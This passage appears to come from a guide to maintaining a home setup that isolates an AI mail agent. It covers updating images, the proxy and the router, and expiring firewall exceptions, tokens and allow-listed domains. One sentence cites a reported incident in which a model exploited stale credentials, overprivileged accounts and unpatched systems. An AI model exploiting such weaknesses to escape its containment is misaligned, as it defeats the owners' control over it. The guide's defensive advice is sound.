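The setup suits a home user only while somebody maintains it. SANS lists stale credentials, accounts with too many rights and unpatched systems among the weaknesses that the model exploited in the Hugging Face incident. All three problems tend to build up when a machine is neglected.

Trail of Bits now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because older "stable" releases can receive security fixes late or not at all. It bases this view on a test with a model built for attack. For the mail agent, a supported release with automatic security updates should be enough, and the next scheduled wipe is a good time to move to the current release.

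Updating the laptop doesn't update the software inside container images. In the folder that holds the agent's build instructions, this command makes a new image from current parts:

```
docker build --pull --no-cache -t agent-image .
```

The owner downloads updates for the proxy with `docker pull ubuntu/squid`. Existing containers keep using the old images until the owner deletes and recreates them, so it's easy to download a fix and never run it. The router also needs updates, preferably automatic ones, and needs replacing when its maker stops supplying them.

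Rules go out of date if nobody updates them. If the owner replaces the everyday computer and deletes its address reservation, a new television may get the old address, and with it the exception for remote login. A small company on the proxy's list may let its domain name lapse, and the proxy will then allow connections to whoever registers the name next. Tokens issued for a trial that ended in March may still work in December.

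Exceptions added for convenience do the most damage, because each one seems reasonable at the time. The agent has to print one page, so the owner opens the route to the printer on a Sunday afternoon and forgets to close it. The owner can keep a short list of exceptions on the everyday computer, each with a date, a reason and a day on which it ends:

```
2026-12-06  laptop to printer, port 631  print one itinerary  ends 2026-12-06
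```

Some routers can switch a rule off on a schedule, which is more dependable than a reminder. At each scheduled wipe, the owner can restore the original rules and add back only the exceptions that are still needed, so forgotten exceptions don't stay open.
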